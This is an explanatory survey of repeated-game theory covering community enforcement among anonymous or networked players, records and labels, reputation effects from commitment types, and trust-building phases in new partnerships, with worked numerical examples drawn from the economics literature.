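A cheated partner can retaliate only if she meets the cheat again and recognizes him. In a large market she may never get the chance, so the threat of retaliation has to come from people who weren't involved in the original deal. In the standard model, N players are randomly paired in every round and play the prisoner's dilemma. In the anonymous version, each player sees what her partner does but not who the partner is, and learns nothing about the other pairs.

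### Contagion

Michihiro Kandori studied this setting in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992). Under his contagion strategy, a player cooperates until she meets a defector and from then on defects against everyone. Her later partners do the same, so defection spreads through the population and eventually reaches the player who started it.

Suppose there are four players and g = ℓ = 1. Ann defects on Bob, so from the next round both of them defect. With probability 1/3 they meet each other and the defection doesn't spread that round. Otherwise each meets one of the two remaining cooperators, and from then on all four defect. Ann therefore exploits one more person before cooperation collapses. Defecting earns her 2 + 4δ/(3 − δ) in total, while cooperating earns her 1/(1 − δ), so she cooperates if δ is at least about 0.69, compared with 1/2 if she had a fixed partner.

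In a larger population Ann can exploit more people first. The number of defectors can at most double in each round, so defection takes at least ten rounds to reach 1,000 people and twenty to reach a million. Because the spread is roughly exponential, the patience required rises only slowly with the population size N. Wolitzky's condition is that (1 − δ) log N is close to zero.

### Why a patient player may not pass the punishment on

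These calculations show that nobody wants to start the contagion, but not that people would pass it on. Subgame perfection can't test this directly, because players see only their own matches and so never all know what has happened so far. Theorists instead use sequential equilibrium, which requires each player's strategy to be optimal given reasonable beliefs about what happened in matches she didn't see.

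In the same four-player example, suppose that g = 0.1 and ℓ = 0.2. Ann has just defected on Bob, who believes that nobody else has seen a defection. Under the contagion strategy, he should defect in the next round. If he cooperates once instead, he loses 0.2 if he meets Ann and 0.1 if he meets a cooperator, for an expected loss of about 0.13. But a cooperator he meets will keep cooperating for another round, and Bob has a one-in-three chance of meeting them again and earning 1.1. This adds about 0.24δ to his expected payoff. Bob therefore defects as the strategy requires only if δ is below about 0.55.

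Deterring Ann's original defection requires a δ of at least 0.21. So contagion works in this example when δ is between 0.21 and 0.55, and fails when the players are more patient.

Kandori proved that contagion is a sequential equilibrium for patient players if ℓ is large enough, because cooperating with a possible defector is then too risky. Pei (2023) points out in the slides for *Lecture 16* that ℓ has to become implausibly large as the population grows.

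Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, removed the condition on ℓ by making the punishment milder. In one method, a public lottery declares an amnesty after some rounds, and everyone then cooperates again. If δ is 0.9 and the chance of an amnesty is 0.6, the punishment continues with probability 0.4, so each further round of it has a weight of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. This weight is within the range where contagion works in the example.

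The method works for any g and ℓ because, as Ellison proved, one more defector makes less difference when more people are already defecting. He sets the chance of an amnesty so that a player is just indifferent about starting a contagion. Once a contagion has started, spreading it adds less harm than starting it would, so everyone who has seen a defection prefers to defect.

The other method, which needs no lottery, is to treat the repeated game as several separate games played in rotation. With ten games, a defection in round 1 affects behavior only in rounds 11, 21, 31 and so on. At δ = 0.9, the effective discount factor within each game is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which is again in the range.

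Amnesties also make contagion less fragile. In Kandori's version, a single mistake eventually destroys all cooperation, but under Ellison's lottery it disrupts cooperation for only a limited number of rounds. However, the punishments must match the players' exact patience, which in practice nobody knows. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, study equilibria that hold at every high enough discount factor, and find that how restrictive this requirement is depends on what the players can observe.

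### Other games and the full folk theorem

Contagion relies on defection being the best action whatever the partner does. In a market, though, a buyer who refuses to trade may hurt herself. Suppose ten buyers and ten sellers meet at random, and a buyer's payoffs are those of the investor in the trust game: 1 if she trusts an honest seller, −1 if she trusts one who shirks, and 0 if she refuses. A buyer whose first seller shirks knows that the other nine are probably still honest, so trusting again gives her an expected payoff of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Refusing would give her 0 and might turn an honest seller against other buyers.

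Deb and González-Díaz (2010), in *Community Enforcement beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma*, solve this by delaying the punishment. In a long opening phase, sellers are honest and a cheated buyer keeps trusting. In a second phase, sellers shirk and buyers put up with it. Honest trade then resumes permanently. A buyer who was cheated in the first phase stops trusting at the start of the second. By then she believes the cheating began in the first round and many other buyers have seen it, so her own refusal will hardly affect how far the punishment spreads. Refusing also saves her money, because sellers are shirking. The strategies work for every δ above some threshold, so they don't need Ellison's tuning.

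Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2019) later proved a much more general result in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching*. In almost any stage game, patient players can sustain essentially every feasible payoff above the minmax level without names, records or conversation. These payoffs can favor some players over others.

The players in this construction communicate through their moves. A player sends one message by choosing an unusual action throughout the first half of a set period, and another by choosing it throughout the second half, while everyone else sticks to the usual action. If the period is long enough, she will almost certainly meet everyone in each half. A player who tries to interfere can garble the message but is very unlikely to change it into the other one, and a garbled message leads to punishment for everyone.

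The other players can also work out what any one player did in a given round by pooling what they saw. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, mutual cooperation always involves two people, so if an odd number of the others report mutual cooperation, the remaining player must have cooperated too.

Deb and colleagues use their construction as a benchmark and call it "much too complicated" to describe how people behave. If sufficiently patient players can in principle do without money, credit bureaus and ratings, the case for these institutions must rest on impatience, large populations or the need for something simpler.

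### A few people who always defect

The positive results assume that everyone is rational and knows that everyone else is. Ellison warned that a single "crazy" player who always defected would undo contagion, and that assuming universal rationality was fairly implausible in large populations. In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) suppose that each player has some fixed, independent chance of being a "bad type" who always defects. They show that in a large anonymous population, average payoffs are then close to those of mutual defection in every Nash equilibrium, not only those that rely on contagion, however small the chance is and however patient the players are.

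The proof supposes that a rational player imitates a bad type. If there are n real bad types, the population then behaves as it would with n + 1 of them and no imitator. In a large population, n and n + 1 bad types are almost equally likely, so the other players can't react strongly to the difference. If they did, they would also react strongly to ordinary variation in the number of bad types. The imitator therefore faces nearly the same behavior from others as before, and she gains in every round in which she would otherwise have cooperated. Her equilibrium strategy can do about as well only if she hardly ever cooperates under it.

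Among 10,000 people who each have a 1% chance of being a bad type, the probability of any particular number of bad types is at most about 4%. With g = ℓ = 1, their bound then limits the average payoff to about 0.16 a round, compared with 1 if everyone cooperated. With a million people, the limit is about 0.016.

### Why recognizing partners is not enough

People can usually recognize those they deal with, so they can punish a cheat without punishing everyone else. If each pair meets often, every pair can sustain cooperation by using grim trigger separately. But in a population of 1,000, two particular people meet on average only once in 999 rounds. At δ = 0.99, future cooperation with one partner is worth 99/999, or about 0.1, which won't deter a player who can gain 1 by cheating. Players would need a δ of about 0.999 to sustain cooperation within each pair.

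When (1 − δ)N is large, people meet each particular partner too rarely to care about that relationship. In *Communication and Community Enforcement* (2020), Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that with a small chance of bad types, average payoffs again approach those of mutual defection as (1 − δ)N grows, even though players recognize and remember their partners.

As explained above, punishing everyone together is useless when there are bad types, so strangers must learn which individual cheated. Without conversation, a player can inform others only by cooperating or defecting, which conveys one bit (a yes or no) per round. Keeping track of N people takes a number of bits, and therefore of rounds, proportional to N. With many players, information about cheating spreads too slowly for the threat of punishment to deter it.

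Gossip removes this bottleneck. Suppose each player keeps a blacklist of people who have defected on a cooperator. Partners exchange lists before they play, then defect only against people on their lists. Everyone who hears of a cheat passes the news on, so the number who know roughly doubles each round, and the whole population knows within a number of rounds proportional to log N. The cheat can't prevent this by keeping quiet. Cooperation is then possible if (1 − δ) log N is small, which is a far weaker requirement. At δ = 0.99 and N = 1,000, (1 − δ)N is 10, but (1 − δ) log N is about 0.07.

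Blacklists alone give only an approximate equilibrium. It is unlikely, but Ann could hear about so many defectors that she thinks Bob is the only other rational player left. She should then defect on him too, because they will rarely meet again. Bob may worry that she has reached this conclusion, and cooperation can break down. Sugaya and Wolitzky obtain an exact equilibrium with more complicated strategies. Players cooperate only after learning that enough others are rational, and the community later excuses those who defected because they hadn't yet learned this.

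The number of possible messages has to grow exponentially with N, so a message must be long enough to label each person in a sizable share of the population "good" or "bad". Knowing the average level of cooperation doesn't help, because it doesn't identify individuals. The model also assumes that bad types use gossip selfishly, to get others to cooperate with them. People who spread lies simply to cause harm would make cooperation harder to sustain.

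Other solutions depend on the setting. In an earlier draft, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) note that a community can split into smaller groups, though this gives up some gains from trade. In *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022) find that rewarding individuals for voluntary contributions to a public good isn't enough in a large population if bad types never contribute.

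### Watching many people through a limited signal

A similar limit applies when everyone sees the same public signal. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, vary the number of players N, their patience δ and the information K that the signal conveys each round, measured roughly in bits. If (1 − δ)N/K is very large, players can do little better than if they cared only about the current round. This holds even without bad types, as long as some random noise affects each player's conduct separately.

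Random checks show where the ratio comes from. Suppose an inspector checks 10 of 10,000 players at random each round, so each player has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being checked, and anyone caught defecting loses all future cooperation. At δ = 0.99, future cooperation is worth 99, so the expected loss from defecting is about 0.1, far less than the gain of 1. The ratio (1 − δ)N/K here is 10. Cooperation becomes possible if the inspector checks a few hundred players per round or if the players are much more patient. Other systems with the same amount of information can't do much better than random checks of this kind.

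The latest version, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), replaces K with the signal's channel capacity, the most information it can carry about the players' actions. Cooperation is impossible when the capacity per person is much smaller than the discount rate, 1 − δ. Group punishments are far less effective at sustaining cooperation than individual ones. According to Wolitzky, if all players must be rewarded or punished together, 1 − δ has to shrink almost exponentially as the group grows.

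### Records that show only a player's own acts

In a very large market, partners may never meet again or share any acquaintances. They can still cooperate if each sees some record of the other's past. The simplest kind, a first-order record, depends only on a player's own actions. It might list each time she cooperated or defected, but not what her partners did.

Such a record doesn't show whether a defection was a betrayal or a justified punishment. Let R be how much higher a player's future payoff is if she adds a cooperation to her record instead of a defection. If her partner is going to cooperate, she gives up g by cooperating, so she does it only if R is at least g. If her partner is going to defect, she loses ℓ by cooperating, so she punishes him only if R is at most ℓ. Since her record doesn't show what her partner did, R is the same in both cases, so she can reward cooperators and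 punish defectors only if g ≤ R ≤ ℓ.

When g is greater than ℓ, no value of R satisfies this. A player whose R is high enough to make her cooperate with cooperators will also cooperate with defectors. Players then treat people with good records no better than anyone else, so nobody has a reason to earn a good record. The only strict equilibrium, meaning one in which any player would lose by changing her strategy, is for everyone always to defect. Whether cooperation can be a strict equilibrium therefore depends on the loss ℓ, which had no effect on the threshold for grim trigger. Wolitzky credits versions of this result to Satoru Takahashi, to Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin, and to his own work with Daniel Clark and Drew Fudenberg.

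Takahashi found cooperative equilibria with g above ℓ, but they require players to be exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and to choose in a way that keeps others cooperating. Heller and Mohlin showed that these equilibria are fragile. In *(Ab)using Indifference*, Barton (2026) proves that, in a different class of repeated games, constructions of this type are impossible if players have even slight private preferences, because a nearly indifferent player will follow her own preference instead of the prescribed strategy.

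Strict cooperative equilibria exist when g < ℓ, and Takahashi uses Ellison's method of splitting the game to bring R into the right range. But with occasional mistakes, cooperation in these equilibria eventually breaks down. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky show that robust cooperation requires a stronger condition than g < ℓ.

First-order records work much better if players can refuse to deal with someone. Players can then punish a partner by refusing instead of defecting, so the defections on a player's record are betrayals. Refusing a partner who was about to cooperate brings no gain, so nobody is tempted to do it and claim it was a punishment.

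More detailed records can even do harm. Wolitzky describes V. Bhaskar and Caroline Thomas's model of lending, in which lenders see what a borrower did in each of the last T rounds. If his only default was T rounds ago, it is about to drop off his record. He then has as much reason to repay as a borrower with a clean record, so lenders will lend to him. That shortens the punishment to T − 1 rounds, and repeating the argument eliminates it. Lenders can avoid this if they see only *whether* he defaulted in the last T rounds, because they can't tell whose default is about to drop off.

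### Good and bad labels

A second-order record also takes account of what the partner did, and this small addition is enough to support cooperation whatever the values of g and ℓ. Wolitzky's proof gives every player a label, which starts as "good". In the prisoner's dilemma, it works as follows:

- Two good players cooperate with each other. In every other pairing, both defect.
- A player keeps her good label as long as both players in each of her matches do the same thing. If one cooperates and the other defects, she becomes bad permanently.

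A good player who defects on another good player becomes bad, and everyone she meets afterwards defects against her. She therefore faces the same choice as under grim trigger with a fixed partner, and the threshold for δ is again g/(1 + g), although she may never meet the same person twice.

If her partner is bad, she expects him to defect. By defecting too, she avoids losing ℓ, and she keeps her label because both have done the same thing. She therefore loses nothing by punishing him, whereas under a first-order record her defection would have counted against her. A bad player can't recover his label and always faces defection, so defecting is his best reply too.

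The rule is harsh on victims, who also lose their labels. In the prisoner's dilemma, penalizing only those who defect on a cooperator, as the blacklists do, would be enough. The stricter rule also works in games where punishing is costly, because it penalizes a good player who fails to punish. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky show that a result of this kind holds despite small errors. Kandori had already proved in 1992 that communities can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if everyone carries a suitable label, such as a membership or a license.

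### When honest dealings often fail

Real transactions can go wrong even when both sides act in good faith. Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, study a large population in which a match succeeds with probability p if both partners cooperate and always fails otherwise. Partners see each other's past successes and failures but not who was to blame. They also never play mutual defection when mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium and is better for both.

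The best strategy under these conditions is a tolerant form of contagion, in which a failure turns a player into a permanent defector only with some probability. The results depend heavily on the temptation to cheat, g. If 90% of honest matches succeed, the highest possible average payoff is about 0.94 when g is 0.2 and 0.69 when g is 0.5, and cooperation is impossible when g is 0.55. When g is above 1, cooperation is impossible however rare failures are.

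Failures also harm fixed partnerships, but less, because the resulting defection doesn't spread to innocent third parties. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that dealing with the wider community works best for low-stakes matters such as advice or job recommendations, and that people have more reason to keep high-stakes dealings within fixed partnerships.

### Networks and ostracism

Most people deal with a limited circle of neighbors, colleagues or relatives. In such a network, how much someone can be induced to cooperate depends on how quickly others would find out if she cheated. In Wolitzky's model, each player chooses how much to contribute to a good that benefits everyone, and sees only what her neighbors do. The most a player can be induced to contribute equals the benefit she would lose as news of her cheating spread and others stopped contributing.

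Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol are connected in a line, with Bob in the middle, and each loses 1 a round for every other person who stops contributing. If Bob cheats, both of the others know by the next round. If Ann cheats, Bob knows by the next round, but Carol finds out a round later. At δ = 1/2, Bob can be induced to contribute up to 2δ = 1 a round, and Ann only up to δ + δ² = 0.75. More generally, when cooperation is at its maximum, more central players contribute at least as much as the others.

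S. Nageeb Ali and David Miller found that when people can have only a few neighbors each, cooperation is greatest in cliques, small groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else, because news of cheating spreads fastest there. Matthew Jackson, Tomas Rodriguez-Barraquer and Xu Tan found a similar structure in a model where neighbors exchange favors and end a friendship when one of them refuses. Threatening a person with the loss of all her friends would be most effective, but friends she hasn't wronged might prefer to forgive her. If a network is to withstand such forgiveness, and a broken friendship is to affect only mutual friends, the network must consist of overlapping cliques.

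People must also be willing to report the news. Ali and Miller show that temporary ostracism can give them a reason to tell the truth, while permanent ostracism cannot. Suppose Bob has cheated Ann, who is about to deal with Carol. Ann could gain 1.5 by cheating Carol, and her future dealings with Carol and with Bob are normally worth 1 each. Before Bob cheated, Ann would have lost 2 by cheating, more than the 1.5 she could gain, so she had reason to stay honest.

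If the community shuns Bob forever, Ann has only her relationship with Carol, worth 1, left to lose. If she reports Bob, Carol will realize that Ann has less to lose and limit their dealings to what Ann can be trusted with. Ann does better by saying nothing and cheating Carol while Carol still trusts her. If the community will instead readmit Bob after a while, Ann's future dealings with him might still be worth 0.7 today. She then has 1.7 to lose by cheating Carol, so she prefers to report Bob and stay in good standing.

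## Theory of reputation as a belief about a player's type

Records and labels sustain cooperation only if people share a rule for responding to them. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, point out that in a standard repeated game, the game after any history is identical to the original game. A seller who has been honest a thousand times is therefore no more likely to be honest next time than a new seller, unless the players happen to be in an equilibrium where he is.

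Theorists get closer to the everyday idea of reputation by assuming that people are unsure what type of player they face. A commitment type follows one fixed rule, such as always being honest, regardless of its payoff. The "bad types" that undo cooperation in large anonymous populations are also commitment types. A selfish player maximizes his payoff. His reputation is the probability others assign to his being a commitment type, which they revise as they watch him. Even a tiny probability can change how selfish players behave, because they may gain by imitating the commitment type.

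### Why a selfish player imitates tit-for-tat

Backward induction rules out cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a slight doubt about a player's type can restore it. In the paper's main model, everyone knows that Ann is selfish, but Ann thinks there is a small chance that Bob can only play tit-for-tat. Otherwise, Bob is selfish too. The players don't discount later rounds.

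Let that chance be 1%, with g = ℓ = 1 and n rounds left to play. The argument goes as follows:

1. If Bob ever departs from tit-for-tat, Ann learns that he is selfish. Backward induction then applies to the remaining rounds, and both get 0 in each of them.
2. Until then, Ann can cooperate until Bob defects and defect from then on. If they cooperated in the last round, this earns her n against a tit-for-tat player and costs her at most 1 against a selfish one, so she can expect at least 0.01n − 1. If she has just defected, she must first accept retaliation, and can expect at least 0.01(n − 1) − 2.
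3. Bob can do nearly as well as Ann by playing tit-for-tat. He then answers every defection but possibly the last, so his total is never more than 3 below hers. He can therefore expect at least 0.01(n − 1) − 5.
4. If Ann has just cooperated and Bob defects, he gets at most 2 now and nothing afterwards. If he cooperates, he gets at least −1 now and 0.01(n − 2) − 5 later. Cooperating is better whenever n is above 802.

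A selfish Bob therefore imitates tit-for-tat until about 800 rounds from the end, and Ann learns nothing about him in that time. She has little reason to defect either. If she defects once and then cooperates again, she gets 2 and then −1, a total of 1 instead of the 2 she would get by cooperating twice. If she did this too often, she would be better off cooperating until the last 800 rounds. Either player might defect in at most about 2,600 rounds in total, whether the game lasts ten thousand rounds or a million.

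These limits are loose. In an example where Bob is certain to play tit-for-tat, the formula of Kreps and colleagues allows defection in the last ten rounds, although Ann should defect only in the last. For a ten-round game with a 1% doubt, the proof doesn't rule out defection in any round, which limits its use for laboratory tests such as the one in Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

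Cooperation is possible even if Ann knows that Bob is selfish, as long as Bob isn't sure that she knows. He then imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving her, and she plays along because she gains from it.

However, the kind of doubt matters. Suppose Ann suspects only that Bob enjoys cooperating with someone who cooperates. She will defect in the last round, so Bob will too, even if he enjoys mutual cooperation, and backward induction still leads to defection in every round. If each player has this suspicion about the other, they can cooperate until near the end, but constant defection is still an equilibrium.

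The same idea resolved the chain-store paradox, which Selten described in 1978. A chain store faces a series of possible competitors, one in each round. An entrant gains 1 if the store accommodates it, but both lose 1 if the store fights. The store would like to fight early entrants to scare off the rest, but by backward induction it never fights and everyone enters. In 1982, Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, added a small chance that the store always fights. A selfish store would then fight early on to protect its reputation, so early competitors stay out. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9*, explains that entry begins only in a final stretch whose length doesn't depend on the number of competitors. With these payoffs and a 1% chance of a store that always fights, this stretch lasts six rounds.

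### Choosing the type can mean choosing the outcome

If there were instead a 1% chance that the store always accommodated, the outcome would not change. Fudenberg and Maskin showed how much the outcome can depend on which type the theorist adds.

In the unequal arrangement described earlier, Ann and Bob cooperate for three rounds and Ann then exploits him for two, leaving him with an average of 0.2 a round. Now the game has a known end, and each player has a 1% chance of being a type who keeps to the pattern until someone breaks it and then defects from then on. If Bob is selfish and breaks the pattern, he gets at most 2 and then nothing. If he keeps to it, he can expect about 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 for each remaining round, minus a possible loss of 1. He therefore accepts the exploitation until about 1,500 rounds from the end, so in a long enough game the pattern lasts for nearly all the rounds.

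The same construction works for any feasible payoffs that are better for both players than a stage-game equilibrium, however small the chance of the special type. Using more complicated types, Fudenberg and Maskin extended the result to essentially every outcome above the minmax level, as in the folk theorem.

Uncertainty about a player's type therefore doesn't favor cooperation in itself. Kreps and his colleagues obtained cooperation because they chose tit-for-tat as the alternative to selfishness. Their model makes a testable prediction only if there is independent evidence about which types people think they might face.

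### A guaranteed payoff for a patient seller

In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) found a prediction that largely avoids this problem. They studied one long-lived player who faces a series of short-lived players, each of whom plays once. They asked how little the long-lived player could earn, rather than working out the equilibria, which would depend on every possible type.

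In one example, a seller chooses high or low quality while each new buyer chooses a premium or a basic product. The table gives the seller's payoffs.

| | Buyer chooses premium | Buyer chooses basic |
|---|---|---|
| **High quality** | 1 | −1 |
| **Low quality** | 2 | 0 |

A buyer chooses the premium product only if she thinks high quality is at least 50% likely. Later buyers see the quality of every past sale, whichever product it was. If the seller could commit to high quality, he would earn 1 a round. But if he is patient and buyers know that he is selfish, he can earn anything from 0 to 1 in equilibrium.

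Now suppose buyers initially think there is a 1% chance that the seller is an honest type who always supplies high quality. Let μ, the seller's reputation, be this probability at the start of a round, and let P be the total probability the buyer assigns to high quality across both types. If quality turns out to be high, μ rises to μ/P by Bayes' rule. So when the buyer thinks low quality is more likely than high (P < 1/2), a high-quality sale more than doubles the seller's reputation.

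At most six buyers can have such doubts about a seller who always supplies high quality. Starting from 0.01, six doublings bring his reputation to 0.64, and a seventh would take it above 1, the maximum for a probability. The general formula gives a limit of ln 0.01/ln 0.5, or about 6.6. After six doubting buyers, every buyer chooses the premium product.

The worst case for the seller is that the six doubting buyers come first. With T such rounds, the bound in Pei (2021), in *Lecture 2*, is

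(1 − δᵀ) × worst payoff + δᵀ × commitment payoff.

At δ = 0.99, δ⁶ is about 0.94, so by always supplying high quality the seller gets an average of at least 0.06 × (−1) + 0.94 × 1, or about 0.88. A selfish seller can always choose to do this, so he gets at least that much in every Nash equilibrium. Without the 1% doubt, he might have earned 0.

The prior has little effect because the guarantee depends only on its logarithm. Even if the chance of an honest type is one in a million, at most 19 buyers will doubt the seller, and he is still guaranteed a payoff of about 0.65. Patience matters much more. At δ = 0.9 and a prior of 1%, the six bad rounds reduce the guarantee to 0.06.

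Buyers may also believe in many other types without weakening the guarantee, as long as the honest type keeps its 1%. They only have to become convinced that the seller will supply high quality, even if they still doubt that he is the honest type. The result doesn't imply that he will always supply high quality, and in some equilibria he may do better by occasionally supplying low quality.

He would earn more if buyers expected high quality from him only two-thirds of the time. They would still choose the premium product, and he would average 4/3. But Mailath and Samuelson show that this reputation takes longer to secure, because buyers find it harder to tell such a seller from one they shouldn't trust.

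### Buyers who learn nothing and partners who plan ahead

The guarantee doesn't hold in the trust game, although the payoffs look similar to those in the product-choice game. There, the seller could prove himself to buyers who didn't trust him, but a trustee can show that he is honest only if someone invests. An investor who keeps her stake learns nothing about whether the trustee would have returned it, so later investors are as doubtful as the first. Mailath and Samuelson describe an equilibrium in which nobody ever invests, even though the trustee may be honest.

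A second difficulty arises when the other player is also long-lived. *Reputation in perturbed repeated games* proves that the guaranteed payoff is then generally lower. Wolitzky explains why with the example of a player who has to be persuaded to cooperate. This player may believe that her partner will stay honest while she distrusts him but will punish her once she changes her behavior. His repeated honesty doesn't disprove this. A short-lived buyer doesn't have this worry because she won't be there for the next round.

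This can happen even when the players want the same thing. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas, two players each choose between two options, and each gets 1 if both choose the first and 0 otherwise. Each player might be a type who always chooses the first option. If this type is unlikely enough and both players are very patient, there is still an equilibrium in which they earn almost nothing. So Levine and Fudenberg's result doesn't determine what two equally patient partners will do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

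### Reputations that fade

Now suppose buyers see only whether each product worked. A product works with probability 0.9 if the seller makes an effort and 0.5 if he doesn't. Shirking saves him 1 and raises the chance of failure by 0.4, so buyers who know he is selfish can deter him only if a failure costs him at least 1/0.4 = 2.5 in future profit. Even if he always makes an effort, he suffers this loss one time in ten, so he can average no more than 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

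Fudenberg and Levine proved in 1992 that their bound extends to noisy outcomes. With a small chance of a type who always makes an effort, a sufficiently patient seller earns close to 1 in every equilibrium, which is more than he could earn in any equilibrium if buyers knew him to be selfish. But Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2003) that a selfish seller's reputation can't last, because buyers almost surely find out in the long run that he is selfish.

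A good reputation reduces what a seller loses by shirking. Suppose a buyer is 99% sure that the seller is the committed type and thinks that a selfish one would always shirk. A failure lowers her confidence only to about 95%, so she still buys the premium product. A selfish seller can therefore shirk now and then with little immediate damage to his reputation, but over time the extra failures reveal his type. If buyers expected a selfish seller to make an effort every time, they would learn nothing about his type from failures, and he would have no reputational reason to make the effort.

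Both results can be true because they concern different parts of the game. At δ = 0.99, the rounds after the 500th make up less than 1% of the seller's discounted payoff, so he can earn nearly 1 on average and still lose his reputation eventually. The loss matters more to later buyers and to anyone studying a long-running market. When buyers see his effort perfectly, a reputation can last forever, because a single lapse exposes him.

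Reputations can also persist if buyers keep getting new reasons for doubt. Wolitzky describes a model by Mehmet Ekmekci, Olivier Gossner and Andrea Wilson in which a new owner may take over the firm in any round. If the chance of a takeover is 1% and the chance that a new owner is committed is also 1%, the seller's guarantee at any later date is similar to what it would be at the start with a prior of 1 in 10,000. This roughly doubles the number of doubtful rounds.

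Limited memory has a similar effect. In Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz's model, buyers see only a fixed number of recent rounds. The seller exploits them whenever his visible record is clean, then slowly regains their trust and exploits them again. For some payoffs, however, a patient seller can still secure almost the full commitment payoff even if each buyer sees only how often he supplied high quality in his last few sales.

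*The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026) shows that reputation effects can disappear when buyers slightly overestimate the committed type. In the example above, buyers might think the committed type's products work 91% of the time when the true figure is 90%. No seller can reach 91%, so even after years of effort, a seller's record looks more like that of a selfish seller who is trying hard than the committed type's. A patient selfish seller then earns at most 0.75 in every equilibrium, as if buyers had been certain he was selfish.

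The direction of the error can determine whether reputation survives, but its size doesn't matter. If buyers thought the committed type made an effort only two-thirds of the time, they would expect its products to work about 77% of the time. If they mistakenly estimated 78%, a seller could match that by working slightly more often, so he could still benefit from a reputation. Vong shows that, in general, whether reputation survives depends on whether some behavior could produce the results that buyers associate with commitment.

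### Records that the seller can edit

Sellers can sometimes get bad reviews removed by paying customers or threatening to sue them. Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, studies a product-choice game in which a seller can erase the record of his action in a round for less than the cost of supplying high quality. An honest type always supplies high quality and never erases anything. Buyers see the actions that remain on record, but not how many are missing or how long the seller has been in business.

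A dishonest seller who erases his low-quality sales has a clean record, but a shorter one than an honest seller who has been in business as long. Buyers therefore judge sellers by the length of their records. If honest sellers usually stay in business for a long time, most of them have long records, and a short one looks suspicious even when nearly all sellers are honest, so new sellers face a long period of distrust.

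But an opportunistic seller won't supply high quality for long without a reward. He could keep his current reputation by cheating and erasing the evidence, so each addition to his record must raise his future payoff by enough to make honesty worthwhile. His payoff can't keep rising at that rate forever, which limits how long it can take to build a perfect reputation.

When sellers stay in business long enough, these requirements conflict. They can be reconciled only if opportunistic sellers reveal themselves with some probability, after which they earn 0. Since these sellers are willing to reveal themselves, their payoff from the start must also be close to 0. Some still build long records and then earn more than 1 per round, but the cost of building those records cancels the gain. Showing buyers only part of the honest type's history doesn't solve the problem when honest sellers are uncommon.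 *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) shows that when players throughout a community choose which signals to keep in their records, longer expected lifespans can even reduce the highest level of cooperation the community can sustain.

### When the fear of looking bad destroys trade

In all these models, wanting a good reputation at least pushes a seller towards honesty. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows that it can do the opposite and wipe out all the gains from trade.

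Their example is a car mechanic. Half the cars need a new engine and half need only a tune-up, but customers can't tell which. The right repair is worth 1 to a customer and the wrong one is worth −2. A good mechanic wants what is best for his customers, while a bad one replaces every engine. Each customer visits once and knows which repairs earlier customers received, but not which they needed.

If a good mechanic is honest, a customer's expected payoff from hiring a mechanic who is bad with probability p is (1 − p) − 0.5p, so the customer should hire him as long as p is at most 2/3. But replacing an engine makes a mechanic look worse. If p is above 1/2, a replacement pushes it above 2/3 and he loses all future customers. A tune-up proves that he is good, so a good mechanic who is patient enough will recommend one even when the car needs an engine. Customers who foresee this expect the wrong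 repair half the time, for an average payoff of −0.5, and don't hire him.

So customers stop hiring once p is above 1/2, and the same reasoning applies at this new limit. One replacement raises any p above 1/3 to more than 1/2, so the limit falls to 1/3, then to 1/5, then to 1/9, and so on towards 0. However unlikely a bad mechanic is, a good mechanic who is patient enough ends up with almost no business. He can't win customers back, because he can't show that he is honest without a car to repair.

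*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2004) identifies two features that make this possible: customers can refuse to take part, and anything the mechanic might do to make hiring him worthwhile could also be read as a sign that he is bad. Both are present here, since a customer wants a mechanic who will replace an engine when necessary. Ely and Välimäki also show that the loss can be avoided if customers are long-lived. A customer who will need many repairs has a reason to try a doubtful mechanic, because she can use what she learns on later visits.

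## Theory of trust built in steps

Reputation can deter cheating only if later partners learn about the cheating. In many relationships, people can leave a partner and start again with someone who doesn't know how they behaved. A worker who loses his job for shirking may find another in a town where nobody knows him, and a borrower who defaults may go to a new lender.

Wolitzky describes a simple model of such relationships. Members of a very large population pair up and play the prisoner's dilemma. After each round, either partner can end the relationship, and both then find new partners immediately. Nobody can tell whether a new partner has just joined the population or has just cheated someone else. Partners die together, and each pair survives to the next round with probability γ, which plays the role of δ.

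In this setting, players can't cooperate in every round. If every new pair cooperated from the start, a player could defect, leave and defect on the next partner, earning 1 + g in every round instead of 1. Greater patience wouldn't prevent this, because defecting wouldn't reduce her later payoffs.

### Waiting before cooperating

The solution is to make new relationships worth less than old ones. Suppose that new partners both defect for T rounds, then cooperate for as long as they live, and that any deviation from this plan ends the relationship. The first T rounds are a trust-building phase.

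In average payoffs, an established relationship is worth 1 and a new one is worth γᵀ, because it pays nothing for T rounds. A player who cheats an established partner gets 1 + g now and starts a new relationship in the next round if she survives. This is worth (1 − γ)(1 + g) + γ × γᵀ. It is no better than staying honest if

γᵀ⁺¹ ≤ γ − (1 − γ)g.

There are no other temptations. Cooperating during the wait would only lose ℓ, and leaving early would mean waiting all over again.

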